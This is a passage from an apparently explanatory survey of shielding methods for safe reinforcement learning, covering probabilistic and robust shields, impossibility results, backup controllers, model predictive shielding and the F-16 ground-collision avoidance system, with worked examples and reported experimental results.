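In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues computed delta-shields while the agent was acting. They used a two-player version of *Snake* in which a snake can change direction only at crossings. While the snake travelled along a corridor, the program analysed the choices at the next crossing. It could analyse 17 steps ahead in under a second, whereas the ten-step shield for the largest *Pac-Man* maze had taken hours to compute in advance. The shielded snake never lost through a collision during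 training, and afterwards it won about 96% of its games, compared with 54% for a snake trained without a shield.

### How small risks add up

Neither kind of shield limits the risk over a whole run. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a walk of four steps. At each step, the agent can take action A, which always moves it on safely, or action B, which moves it on with probability 0.9 and causes harm with probability 0.1. The rule limits the probability of harm within the four steps to 0.1. Taking B once satisfies the rule, but a plan to take B twice breaks it because the risk rises to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

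Now consider a probabilistic shield with a threshold of 0.1. Whenever the agent proposes B, it could still take A at every later step, so the lowest achievable risk after B is exactly 0.1. The shield therefore allows B at all four steps. An agent that takes B every time comes to harm with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, more than three times the threshold.

The shield could instead record when the agent takes B and forbid B afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues prefer not to do this, arguing that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict the agent because of risks it has already survived. Forbidding B altogether would work here, but in other environments the same approach can leave the agent with no permitted action even though safe policies exist.

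The disagreement is partly about which risk the threshold should limit. If it limits the risk from the present moment onwards, an agent that has survived one risk can reasonably take another up to the same limit. But an aviation authority that accepts one crash in 1,000 flights is limiting the risk over a whole flight, and a threshold of 0.001 at every step doesn't guarantee that. In the windy delivery world, too, a threshold of 0.05 did not mean that at most 5% of flights would crash.

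Jansen and colleagues noted in their original paper that, even with a shield, a series of bad choices can break the rule with high probability. They considered having the shield assume the worst about the agent's later decisions, but found that this might block every action. Brorholt and colleagues state that their shield ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable. These shields guarantee that the safest course of action always remains open, though the agent may not take it.

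### Why no shield can have both guarantees

Heck and colleagues asked whether a better design could close the gap. They considered a very general kind of post-shield, which has access to the environment's exact probabilities and the run's full history so far. At each step, the shield receives the agent's proposed choice, which may be a random mixture of actions, and either passes it on or changes it. The limit, ν, applies to the probability of ever reaching a harmful state during the run.

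They then restated the two theorems about worst-case shields, correctness and minimum interference, for this setting:

- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the combination of agent and shield reaches harm with probability at most ν.
- **Strong permissiveness:** if a policy already keeps the probability of harm at or below ν, the shield never changes any of its choices.

When the limit ν is 0, the classical worst-case shield has both properties. Heck and colleagues proved that, for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield has both.

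An environment with five states is enough. From the starting state, a fair coin toss sends the agent to a left state or a right state. In either one, the agent can act carefully, which leads to a safe final state, or recklessly, which leads to harm. The limit ν is 0.5. If we leave out random mixtures, there are four policies:

| Choice in the left state | Choice in the right state | Probability of harm | Within the limit? |
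|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0 | yes |
| reckless | careful | 0.5 | yes |
| careful | reckless | 0.5 | yes |
| reckless | reckless | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield had both properties and we placed it around the policy that is reckless on both sides. When the coin sends the agent left, the shield either changes the reckless action or lets it through.

If the shield changes it, the shield also changes the action of the policy that is reckless on the left and careful on the right, because that policy has done exactly the same things in a run that goes left. That policy's risk is only 0.5, which is within the limit, so the shield has interfered with a safe policy and is not strongly permissive.

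If the shield lets the reckless action on the left through, it must change the one on the right, because otherwise harm would be certain. In a run that goes right, the policy that is careful on the left and reckless on the right is indistinguishable from the one that is reckless on both sides, so the shield changes its action too. This policy is also within the limit, so the shield again fails to be strongly permissive. Both cases contradict the assumption, so no such shield exists.

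The argument extends to any other limit if chance determines part of the outcome in advance. For a limit of 0.1, the first move could lead directly to harm with probability 0.05, directly to safety with probability 0.85, and to the left and right states with probability 0.05 each. The agent can then act recklessly in one of those two states without exceeding the limit, but not in both.

More memory or computing power would not help the shield, because the probability of harm depends on what the policy would do in every possible run, and the shield observes only one. When the coin lands on the left, the run doesn't show what the agent would have done if the coin had landed on the right. An absolute rule that harm must never happen avoids this difficulty, because it requires every run to be free of harm, and a shield can check that one run at a time.

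### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield cannot observe the other runs, so it has to rely on an assumption about them. Heck and colleagues define two shields based on opposite assumptions.

The *optimistic shield* assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in every run except the present one. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken. Each step adds the amount by which the agent's choice raised the lowest achievable probability of harm, multiplied by the probability of having reached that point. The shield allows any action until the next choice would take the total above ν minus the lowest achievable probability of harm at the start. It then permits only the safest actions.

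The *pessimistic shield* assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible in every other run. Using the same weights, it adds up how much the agent's choices have reduced the greatest possible risk. It permits risky actions only when this total is large enough to bring the worst-case risk down to ν.

In the four-step walk, the optimistic shield lets the agent take B at the first step. This uses up the whole allowance of 0.1, so only A remains for the other three steps. The pessimistic shield starts from the worst case of 0.34 and blocks B. Each time the agent takes A, the worst case falls, to 0.27, 0.19 and then 0.1, which is within the allowance, so the shield allows B at the fourth step.

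Both shields keep an agent that makes no random choices within the limit here, because every run that has not ended in harm follows the same path. In the coin-toss environment, however, the optimistic shield allows the reckless action on each side because it assumes the agent would be careful on the other. It therefore leaves an agent that is reckless on both sides unchanged, and that agent is certain to come to harm. The pessimistic shield blocks the reckless action on both sides, which is safe but also forbids the two policies that are reckless on only one side, both of which are within the limit.

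The optimistic shield is strongly permissive, but it guarantees only that the choices it has let through in the present run are consistent with some safe policy. The pessimistic shield is strongly safe, but it may block an agent whenever the agent's choices so far are consistent with some unsafe policy. Delta-shields do not meet even these weaker standards of safety and permissiveness. For any δ strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct one environment where the shield lets through a choice that no safe policy would make, and another where it blocks a choice even though every policy is safe.

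### Saturated shields

The pessimistic shield is stricter than it needs to be. In the coin-toss environment, a shield could allow the reckless action on the left and forbid it on the right without the risk ever exceeding 0.5. Heck and colleagues call such a shield *saturated*, meaning that it is strongly safe but allowing one more policy would make it unsafe.

Another saturated shield allows the reckless action only on the right. Others divide the risk, for example by allowing the action with probability up to 0.3 on the left and up to 0.7 on the right. None of these shields is more permissive than the others, because each allows policies that the others forbid.

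Merging safe shields for a probability limit can produce an unsafe shield, which doesn't happen with safe controllers for an absolute rule. If one shield permits recklessness on the left and another permits it on the right, the merged shield permits both, and harm can become certain. Heck and colleagues prove that merging all the saturated shields gives the optimistic shield. The safety rule alone therefore doesn't determine where the agent may take risks, and somebody has to decide.

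Saturated shields exist for every finite MDP and every limit that some policy can meet, but the proof gives no general method of computing one. Heck and colleagues build shields that approach saturation step by step. Their algorithm starts with the strictest shield, which permits only the safest actions, and goes through a log of the agent's behaviour. Each entry consists of a history and the choice the agent made after it. The algorithm adds this choice to the permitted ones, calculates the highest risk that any permitted policy could now produce, and removes the choice if that risk is above ν. The order of the log matters, because accepting an unimportant risk early may rule out a more useful one later.

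An *offline* shield uses an existing log. An *online* shield starts without data and updates after each episode, so it blocks a risky choice the first time and may allow it in the next episode. Updating during an episode would be quicker but unsafe. In the coin-toss environment, the same initial shield would come to permit recklessness on whichever side the run went, so an agent that is reckless on both sides would never be blocked.

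The online shield's guarantee covers each episode separately. With a limit of 5%, a learner may still come to harm in about 50 of 1,000 training episodes.

### How the shields compare

Heck and colleagues tested the shields in four simulated environments: a slippery corridor with a pit, a battery-powered device that had to serve requests, and two drone delivery tasks, the larger with about 87,000 states. In each, they tried an agent that pursued reward and ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. For the reward-seeking agent in the larger drone task, the probability of harm without a shield was 0.912. With a limit of 0.2, the results were as follows:

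| Shield | Does it guarantee the limit? | Probability of harm | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical (worst case) | yes | 0 | 16.0% |
| Pessimistic | yes | 0 | 16.0% |
| Offline | yes | 0.200 | 74.3% |
| Online | yes | 0.197 | 73.3% |
| Delta-shield, additive | no | 0.139 | 91.5% |
| Optimistic | no | 0.586 | 96.7% |

The offline and online shields used almost all of the permitted risk and in return allowed more than four times as many actions as the classical shield. The online shield did nearly as well as the offline one, which had a log of a million steps to work from. The pessimistic shield was no better than the classical one in this task and barely differed from it in the others.

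The additive delta-shield looks best in this table because it stayed within the limit and blocked little, but its behaviour was hard to predict. In the task with the battery-powered device, it blocked none of the reward-seeking agent's actions, even when the limit was 1%, and the probability of harm remained at 0.479. The offline shield kept that probability to 0.010 while allowing 79% of the actions.

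The optimistic shield failed most badly with the random agent. In the larger drone task, the probability of harm was about 78%, against a limit of 1%. This happened because the shield multiplies the extra risk in a run by that run's probability before adding it to a running total. A random agent spreads its behaviour over a huge number of possible runs, so each run is very improbable, the amount added stays close to zero, and the total never reaches the allowance.

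Random behaviour also makes the offline and online shields harder to build, because they permit a choice only after a particular history, and a random agent rarely repeats one. In the smaller drone task, they allowed the random agent little more than the classical shield did. Heck and colleagues also tried a *memoryless* version of the offline shield, which depends only on the current state and so can learn from fewer examples. With a limit of 0.2, it allowed 81% of the random agent's actions in this task, and the offline shield allowed 72%. But in the example in the table, it was as strict as the classical shield, because it could not account for the risk the agent had already taken.

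The shields added only modest computation. Even the slowest one in the main speed comparison answered about 700 queries per second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. All of these guarantees assume the designer knows the environment's probabilities exactly.

### Agents that declare their risks in advance

The impossibility proof depends on the shield having no information about what the agent would have done in other runs, but the agent could supply this information. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) give the agent a risk budget for the whole run. At every step, the agent must declare what its budget would be in each possible next state. The shield ensures that the average of the declared budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, does not exceed the current budget, and that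 no declared budget is lower than the least achievable risk in its state.

In the coin-toss environment, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. Before the coin lands, it might declare a budget of 1 for the left state and 0 for the right, which average 0.5. It may then be reckless on the left but has to be careful on the right. It could also declare the reverse, but it can't declare 1 for both sides. The agent can now follow either of the two policies that defeated the ordinary shield, but not the policy that is reckless on both sides.

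The same budget calculation solves the four-step walk. The agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it takes B, harm has a probability of 0.1 and counts as a budget of 1, which uses up the whole budget (0.1 × 1 = 0.1). The budget for the next step must then be 0, so the agent has to take A from then on. If it takes A first, it keeps the full 0.1 for later.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the probability of harm stays within the limit during and after training, and that the best safe policy remains available, up to a small error that depends on how precisely they compute the least achievable risks. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to environments where the designer knows only a range for each probability. It proves that, under mild conditions, the shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe ones.

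This is consistent with the theorem of Heck and colleagues, which covers shields that must work with any policy and receive only the action it chooses. A budget-based shield needs an agent that also plans how to divide its risk, which the agent must learn along with its task. A designer therefore can't add such a shield to a finished policy that outputs only actions.

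## What happens when the environment must be learned or cannot be fully seen?

The probabilistic shields in the previous section use exact probabilities, such as a 5% chance that the wind pushes a drone off course. Outside a simulator, somebody has to estimate them from data, and the estimates may be wrong. The agent may also not know which state it is in, because something blocks its view or its camera system misreads the scene. A shield can still come with a proof in both cases, but the proof needs more conditions and guarantees less.

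### Ranges instead of single estimates

Suppose a drone has made 100 flights north from cell 4A, and the wind has pushed it into the building on five of them. The obvious estimate of the risk is 5%. If the limit is 10%, a shield that relies on this estimate allows the move, although the true risk may be higher.

A robust shield uses a range of possible values instead. The Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard formula, turns the counts into a range that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. At 95% confidence, five pushes in 100 flights give a range of 1.6% to 11.3%. The shield uses the worst value, 11.3%, and blocks the move. After 50 pushes in 1,000 flights, the range narrows to 3.7%–6.5%, and the shield allows the move.

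An environment has many such probabilities, and any of the ranges could miss the true value. To be 95% confident that all of them are right, the designer divides the allowed 5% chance of error among them. With 1,000 possible transitions, each range can have only a 0.005% chance of being wrong, so the ranges have to be wider.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine these ranges with the risk budgets from the previous section. They treat the unknown probabilities as if an adversary chose them at every step, picking any values within the ranges. The budgets the agent declares for the next states must average no more than its current budget, even under the adversary's worst choice.

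This shield is provably "sound and optimal". *Sound* means that every policy the shield allows keeps the risk within the limit for all probabilities in the ranges. *Optimal* means that for every policy safe in this sense, the shield allows one that earns as much reward, apart from a small error that depends on the precision of the calculation.

"Sound" and "optimal" both refer to the ranges, not directly to the real environment. Under a 10% risk limit, an optimal shield blocks flying north if the range for its risk extends to 11.3%, even if the true risk is 5% and the move is therefore safe. In the real environment, the shield is sound with the stated confidence and only approximately optimal. The reward lost by blocking safe moves shrinks as more samples narrow the ranges.

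The guarantee therefore has two percentages, a limit on risk and a confidence level. The confidence level is how likely the data are to produce ranges that contain the true values. If the ranges do contain them, the risk limit holds for every run, including those during training. Otherwise nothing is guaranteed, and every drone that uses the shield has the same fault. With a 5% limit and 95% confidence, the probability of harm in a run, as judged before collecting the data, could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%.

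Samples alone also cannot prove that something never happens. Even if the wind pushes the drone in none of 100 flights, the range for the probability of a push still extends to 3.6%. The designer must therefore also know either the environment's *graph*, which lists the states that can follow each action, or a minimum probability for every transition that exists. If this minimum is 1%, for example, 368 identical outcomes in a row rule out any other outcome with 95% confidence.

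Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shields on two versions of each of three tasks: managing a data buffer for media streaming, crossing a 15-by-15 grid with bombs, and playing *Pac-Man*. They drew up to 20,000 simulator samples for every action in every state and set the overall confidence at 95%. They compared these shields with one that used the true probabilities and another that used single estimates of them.

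The robust shields kept the risk within the limit wherever the researchers could build them. In a version of *Pac-Man* where the player sometimes slips, small samples gave probability ranges too wide for any shield to meet the limit. With more samples, rewards under the robust shields approached those under a shield that used the true probabilities. Agents using the single-estimate shield often earned good rewards but frequently broke the limit at small and moderate sample sizes. The paper reports the share of safe runs, not the number of violations. Each evaluation covered only 15 runs, and a policy that breaks the rule in 10% of runs would show no violation in about a fifth of such evaluations.

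### Shields from existing records

Sometimes the only data available are records of what another policy did. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) computes a shield from these records, then uses it to train a better policy without further contact with the environment. The designer must know the graph and which states are unsafe. The paper's ranges come from a simpler formula, which gives a margin of about 14 percentage points on either side after 100 samples, so the shield is more cautious than it needs to be.

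At a chosen confidence level, every action the shield allows provably leaves the agent a way to keep its later risk below a threshold. Like most of the probabilistic shields in the previous section, this one does not limit the risk of a whole run.

The experiments compared two existing learning methods with and without the shield on four simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs for each task. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In a *Pac-Man* maze, the worst 1% of runs with a shield earned more reward than the average run without one. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded learners given small data sets produced policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The researchers inferred violations from negative rewards, which only unsafe states could produce, rather than counting them directly.

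### RECREG

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a method that works even if nobody knows the graph. The agent learns a task policy that pursues reward and, at the same time, a backup policy that tries only to avoid breaking the rule. The rule can be any that a safety automaton can check.

When the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes this action and then follows the backup policy. If the estimate is below the allowance for the current step, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the action chosen by the backup policy.

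The risk allowances for all steps must add up to no more than the limit for the run. With a 1% limit and 100 steps, an equal split allows 0.01% per step. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the run then stays within its limit, whatever the task policy proposes, if the estimates are correct and the backup policy meets the limit from the start. However, an equal split is usually too strict.

RECREG has three modes for obtaining the estimates. The *exact* mode calculates them from known probabilities, so its guarantee holds from the first step of training.

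The *model-based* mode counts the outcomes of each action, estimates the transition probabilities and calculates the risk over the next *H* steps. It assumes that if an action is too risky, the danger will appear within those *H* steps. The guarantee then holds with high probability once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. Apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor, the number of trials needed for each action in each state is (*H*/ε′)² times the number of states, where ε′ is the tolerated error and must be smaller than the step's allowance. For 100 states, a horizon of ten steps and an allowance of 0.01%, this is more than a trillion trials, so the theorem offers little assurance in ordinary training.

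The *model-free* mode keeps a table of risks and adjusts the entries according to what happens after each action, without estimating transition probabilities. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the entries converge to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The limit holds once the entries have converged, but the theorem doesn't cover how long convergence takes or how many violations happen first.

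They tested the model-based and model-free modes on nine tasks in small simulated worlds, with required shares of safe runs between 95% and 99%. Ordinary Q-learning, a standard method with no protection, had no safe runs at all in five of the nine. Each mode of RECREG met the requirement in five tasks and fell short in four, usually by no more than about two percentage points. The largest shortfall came in a small version of *Pac-Man*, where the requirement was 99%:

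| Method | Safe runs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without protection | 39.6% | 0.989 |
| Learner with a limit on average cost (CPO) | 97.3% | 0.485 |
| RECREG, model-free | 89.4% | 0.912 |
| RECREG, model-based | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| RECREG, exact | 99.7% | 0.995 |

The agent could be both safe and successful when it had the true probabilities. Without them, the model-free mode missed the safety requirement by almost ten points, and the model-based mode nearly met it but earned almost no reward.

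The exact mode also got more reward than the budget-based shield from the previous section in all four tasks where Goodall and Belardinelli compared the two. They attribute this to budgets making learning harder by adding extra choices to each action.

Tasks with camera images used neural networks instead of tables to predict what would happen next. The theorems apply only if these predictions are accurate enough. These tests allowed a 1% risk at every step, and a game of *Seaquest* could last 27,000 steps, so the allowed risks added up to far more than 100% and set no limit on the risk over a whole game.

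Violations did become rarer. The rule that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver had a violation rate of 0.025%, compared with 0.18% for the same learner without a shield. In three robot-driving tasks, violation rates fell from 5.6–18.8% to 0.4–2.1%, but the robots lost between a fifth and three-fifths of their reward.

### Does collecting the data require unsafe acts?

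Brorholt and colleagues object to any plan to gather data first and build the shield afterwards, because nothing protects the agent while it collects the data. To estimate the risk of flying north from cell 4A, for example, the agent has to fly north from that cell. Learning an environment model may therefore only move the crashes from training to data collection.

The objection applies fully to the theorems about RECREG's model-based and model-free modes, which require the agent to try every action in every state, including the dangerous ones the shield is supposed to block.

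Missing data are less of a problem for robust shields. If an action has no samples, its probability range runs from 0% to 100%, and the shield assumes the worst case. Missing data about a dangerous action therefore make the shield stricter but not unsound. The designer still needs enough knowledge to find at least one course of action that meets the limit, but this can come from records of cautious behaviour.

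However, a shield that blocks every unfamiliar action can't improve, because the agent never collects the data that would show some of those actions to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues leave the shield on while the agent explores, update it as data arrive, and compare two ways of interpreting the ranges. Suppose an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks the action, while an *optimistic* one allows it, which produces data but may exceed the limit. Their method also requires the designer to know the graph.

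Safe learning therefore has to start from some prior knowledge. This can be records, a graph, or, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), a backup controller with a region in which it can keep the system safe. Sampling in a simulator also avoids harm, but the resulting guarantee carries over to the real environment only if the simulator is accurate.

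### Looking ahead with a simulator

A video game's simulator is the environment itself. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) used this in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* to build shields without writing an environment model. They wrote 42 safety rules for 31 games, such as "the duck avoids cars" in *Freeway*, and checked six trained agents against them by running every game from each of its possible random starts.

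All six agents broke 24 of the 42 rules. The only rules that all six kept were four that even random play satisfies more than half the time. Some agents kept rules that people would find hard, such as never losing a life, while many broke simple ones, such as not walking out of bounds. The agents had learned to score well on average, which didn't require keeping these rules.

At each step, the shield used the game's emulator to try every sequence of moves up to a fixed length. It then chose the action the agent rated highest among those that led to no violation within that length. The shield kept all six agents from breaking any of the simple rules, and it also fixed violations of some of the harder ones. It could not prevent a violation that became unavoidable before the search could reach it.

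The method needs an exact copy of the environment that can run ahead of the real one. Such a copy is easy to make for an old console game, but a delivery drone has no exact copy of a street in which to test its actions before flying. Later work tries to use a learned model of the environment instead, and errors in that model weaken the guarantee.

### When the agent cannot tell where it is

So far, the shield has always had access to the current state. In a *partially observable* MDP, the agent receives only an observation, such as a noisy position reading, which may fit several states.

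Because the agent cannot fully see its state, the shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) keeps a list of all the states the agent could be in. After each action, the shield replaces every state on the list with the states that could follow it, then removes those that don't fit the new observation. It allows an action only if the agent can still keep the rule whichever list results.

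Suppose a drone in fog could be in either of two cells, one with a building to the east and the other with a building to the west. The shield blocks both directions, even though one of them is safe in whichever cell the drone occupies. The drone may have to fly north until an observation rules out one of the cells.

A shield of this kind *under-approximates* the safe actions, meaning that it allows only some of them. Carr and colleagues prove that, for a rule such as "never crash", including transitions in the environment model that don't exist in reality only makes the shield stricter, as it does for worst-case shields. Leaving out a real transition can still make the shield unsafe.

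If the rule also requires the agent to reach a goal, the graph has to be exact, because the only route to the goal might depend on an extra transition. The shield doesn't need to know any probabilities in either case.

Carr and colleagues tested the shields on six grid tasks in which agents had to avoid traps, evade or intercept robots, or manage fuel. Without a shield, a standard learner broke the rules an average of 3,153 times over 5,000 training episodes and another 1,023 times after training. With the shield, it never broke them in either phase. Giving the learner the list of possible states without a shield did not keep it safe. When the researchers gradually switched the shield off after the first 1,000 episodes, the learner broke the rules an average of 27 times during training and five times afterwards.

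The tasks had between a few hundred and a few thousand states. Larger tasks are difficult because the number of possible lists roughly doubles with each additional state, so 30 states allow more than a billion lists. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) builds the shield from smaller, connected shields, which limits the length of the lists.

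### When the vision system is wrong

The lists are correct only if the designer knows which observations each state can produce. This is hard to know when a neural network interprets camera images, because the network might occasionally mistake almost anything for anything else. If the designer leaves out a possible mistake, the shield may remove the true state from its list. Including every possible mistake may make a list so long that no action is safe in every state on it.

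In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use error rates instead. They assume that the designer knows how the system moves and has labelled images that show how often the network gives each answer in each state. They use these counts to compute a range for each rate, as robust shields do for transition probabilities. The shield then tracks how likely each state is, given the observations so far.

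The method starts with an ordinary shield for an agent that always knows its state. It allows an action if the probability that this shield would allow it is at least a chosen threshold. Suppose an aircraft is taxiing along a runway, and steering left is safe unless the aircraft is near the left edge. If the observations imply a probability between 85% and 95% that it is not near the edge, the method uses the lower value, 85%. With a threshold of 90%, it blocks the turn.

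Scarbro and Mangal prove that, with high confidence in the data, every allowed action meets a stated level of safety over a limited number of steps. They tested the method on an aircraft-taxiing task and three others. At the strictest setting, about a third of the taxiing runs still failed. A shield like Carr and colleagues', which ignores how likely each mistake is, left the aircraft without an allowed action in 91% of runs. Scarbro and Mangal's method was also too slow for the largest tasks, where only a faster version without the same guarantee would run.

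A shield cannot correct a perception error if its input is the same with or without the error. Suppose the vision system reports "clear runway" both when the runway is clear and when a grey vehicle is parked on it. The shield receives the same report in both cases, so it must make the same decision. If it lets the aircraft move, the aircraft may hit the vehicle, and if it doesn't, the aircraft can never use a clear runway. Letting the shield use past observations helps only if some of them differed between the two cases. Otherwise, the aircraft needs another source of information, such as radar.

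The error rates can also change. The rate for each state doesn't depend on how often the aircraft visits that state, so a new policy doesn't invalidate it. But if all the labelled images show dry runways in daylight, the true rates at night in the rain may lie outside the ranges, in which case the proof no longer applies.

### Guarantees from strongest to weakest

The table ranks the guarantees in this section and the previous ones. The order is approximate because it is hard to compare a guarantee that certainly holds for the next few steps with one that probably holds for a whole run.

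| What the method guarantees | What has to be true | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never breaks the rule | The environment model includes every event and observation that can occur | Worst-case shields; Carr and colleagues |
| The risk in each run stays within a limit | The designer knows the exact probabilities | Budget-based shields; RECREG's exact mode |
| The same, with a stated confidence | The samples come from the real environment, and the designer knows its graph or a minimum probability | Robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues |
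| Each allowed action meets a safety level, with a stated confidence | The data still describe the environment or the vision system | Galesloot and colleagues; Scarbro and Mangal |
| No violation in the next few steps, if the agent can avoid one | An exact simulator can run ahead | Giacobbe and colleagues |
| The risk in each run stays within a limit after enough training, with high probability | The agent has tried every action in every state a very large number of times | RECREG's model-based mode |
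| The risk in each run eventually stays within a limit | The agent keeps trying every action in every state without end | RECREG's model-free mode |
| Violations were rare in tests | Future conditions resemble the tests | RECREG with neural networks |

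## What other designs put a guarantee around a learned policy?

Most of the shields described so far depend on analysing many states in advance to find which actions are safe. This becomes difficult when a state includes continuous quantities such as speed, or when the surroundings change from one run to the next. Other designs avoid most of this analysis. Some need only one controller known to be safe, some use a formula that a person has proved, and others put the rule inside the learner. The designs differ in where the rule is applied, what their designers have proved, and when the proof stops applying.

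One example illustrates several of these designs. A car is travelling at 18 m/s (65 km/h) towards an obstacle 40 m ahead. It can brake at 5 m/s², and its controller chooses an action once a second.

### Backup controllers

A *backup controller* is a simple, verified controller that takes over when the learned policy proposes something that may be unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard arrangement, the *Simplex architecture*, in which a monitor switches control from the main controller to the backup when a violation is near. The main controller may be a person, an ordinary program or a neural network. Engineers can replace it without repeating the safety analysis, which covers only the monitor and the backup.

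A system can reach a state where a violation is unavoidable before it has broken any rule, like the car heading for a cliff in the first section. The monitor therefore has to check whether the backup could still prevent a violation after the next action.

A car that brakes at *b* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*b* to stop. At 18 m/s this is 18²/10 = 32.4 m, so the car in the example can still stop. After one more second, the possibilities are as follows:

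| Action for one second | Distance left | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Can it still stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 24.5 m | 13 m/s | 16.9 m | yes |
| Keep the same speed | 22 m | 18 m/s | 32.4 m | no |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 21 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | no |

None of the three actions causes a collision within the second, but only braking leaves the car able to stop. If the learned policy proposes anything else, the monitor switches to the backup, which brakes. The car must brake for two more seconds by the same calculation. By then it is moving at 3 m/s with 8.5 m to spare, and keeping that speed for a second is safe, so the learned policy can take over again.

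Some systems return control to the learned policy as soon as it is safe. Others keep the backup in charge until a further condition is met, such as a person's approval. Returning control sooner interferes less with the learned policy, but it can make the system switch rapidly back and forth, which wears out equipment and is unpleasant for passengers.

### Model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, turned this check into a general algorithm. At each step, a program simulates the learned policy's proposed action, then simulates the backup controller from the resulting state for up to *N* steps. The action goes ahead if the backup keeps the rule throughout and reaches a region where it can stay safe forever. For the car, this region is the set of states where it is stopped in front of the obstacle.

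A state from which the backup passes this test is called *recoverable*. Bastani proves by induction that the system never leaves the recoverable states:

- The run starts in a recoverable state.
- If the proposed action leads to a recoverable state, the shield allows it, and the next state is recoverable.
- If it doesn't, the backup acts instead. The current state is recoverable, so the backup has a safe path from it, and the next state lies on that path. It is therefore recoverable too.

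Like the proof for game-based shields, this argument holds for any learned policy. But the recoverable states are usually only part of the winning region, because they must be safe under this particular backup, not just under some way of acting. If the car could also avoid the obstacle by swerving, a backup that only brakes would make the shield needlessly strict.

In return, nobody has to analyse all the states beforehand. At each step, the program simulates a single path, which takes time proportional to *N*. If it runs out of time, it can treat the state as unrecoverable. A new obstacle changes the simulation but doesn't require a new shield.

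Bastani builds the backup from a recovery policy that brings the robot to rest and a simple verified controller that keeps it there. The recovery policy can be a neural network because the program checks its path by simulation every time. A poor recovery policy makes the shield stricter but not unsafe.

Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move to the right while balancing a pole. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy kept the pole within its limits even without a shield. In runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy spent almost all of its time in unsafe states, while the shielded policy stayed safe. When he removed the recovery policy, the cart remained safe but hardly moved, because it could not leave the small region where the balancing controller worked.

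The proof assumes that the program predicts the system's motion exactly and that the sensors locate every obstacle. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 40.5 m to stop from 18 m/s. The simulation would still show a safe stop, but the car would hit the obstacle even if it braked immediately.

### A backup controller with learned dynamics

Goodall and Belardinelli, who also developed RECREG, remove the need for exact predictions in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*. Their shield learns how the system moves with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. For each of the next *N* steps, it predicts a region that should contain the true state. An action is safe enough if all these regions avoid harm and the last one lies entirely where the backup can stay safe forever.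 As with the robust shields in the previous section, less data makes the shield stricter.

Each check is allowed a small chance of error, and these chances add up to the limit for the whole run. The theorem also requires accurate uncertainty estimates and predictions that closely follow a bell curve.

In ten simulated tasks, the shield allowed some violations early in training, before the uncertainty estimates had become accurate, but prevented all of them by the end. It earned the highest or joint highest reward among the perfectly safe methods in seven tasks. Learners with only a limit on average cost often earned more reward but broke the rules.

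The most complex task was a simulated robot that had to hop forward without falling. The shield overrode the learned policy at every step, so the backup controller alone earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method depends on a good backup with a large enough safe region, which is still hard to obtain for complex robots.

### Ground-collision avoidance in aircraft

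The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has applied the same principle in F-16 fighter jets since 2014. It continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up, and compares this path with a terrain map. If the path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system performs the manoeuvre.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

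The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Air Combat Command reports that it performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups in testing without a failure. The potential benefit is large because flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, as Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The system has also been introduced on the newer F-35.

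The first of Auto GCAS's main requirements was to do no harm, the second was not to interfere with the pilot, and the third was to prevent collisions. The system therefore doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed, and the pilot can turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this order of priorities was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

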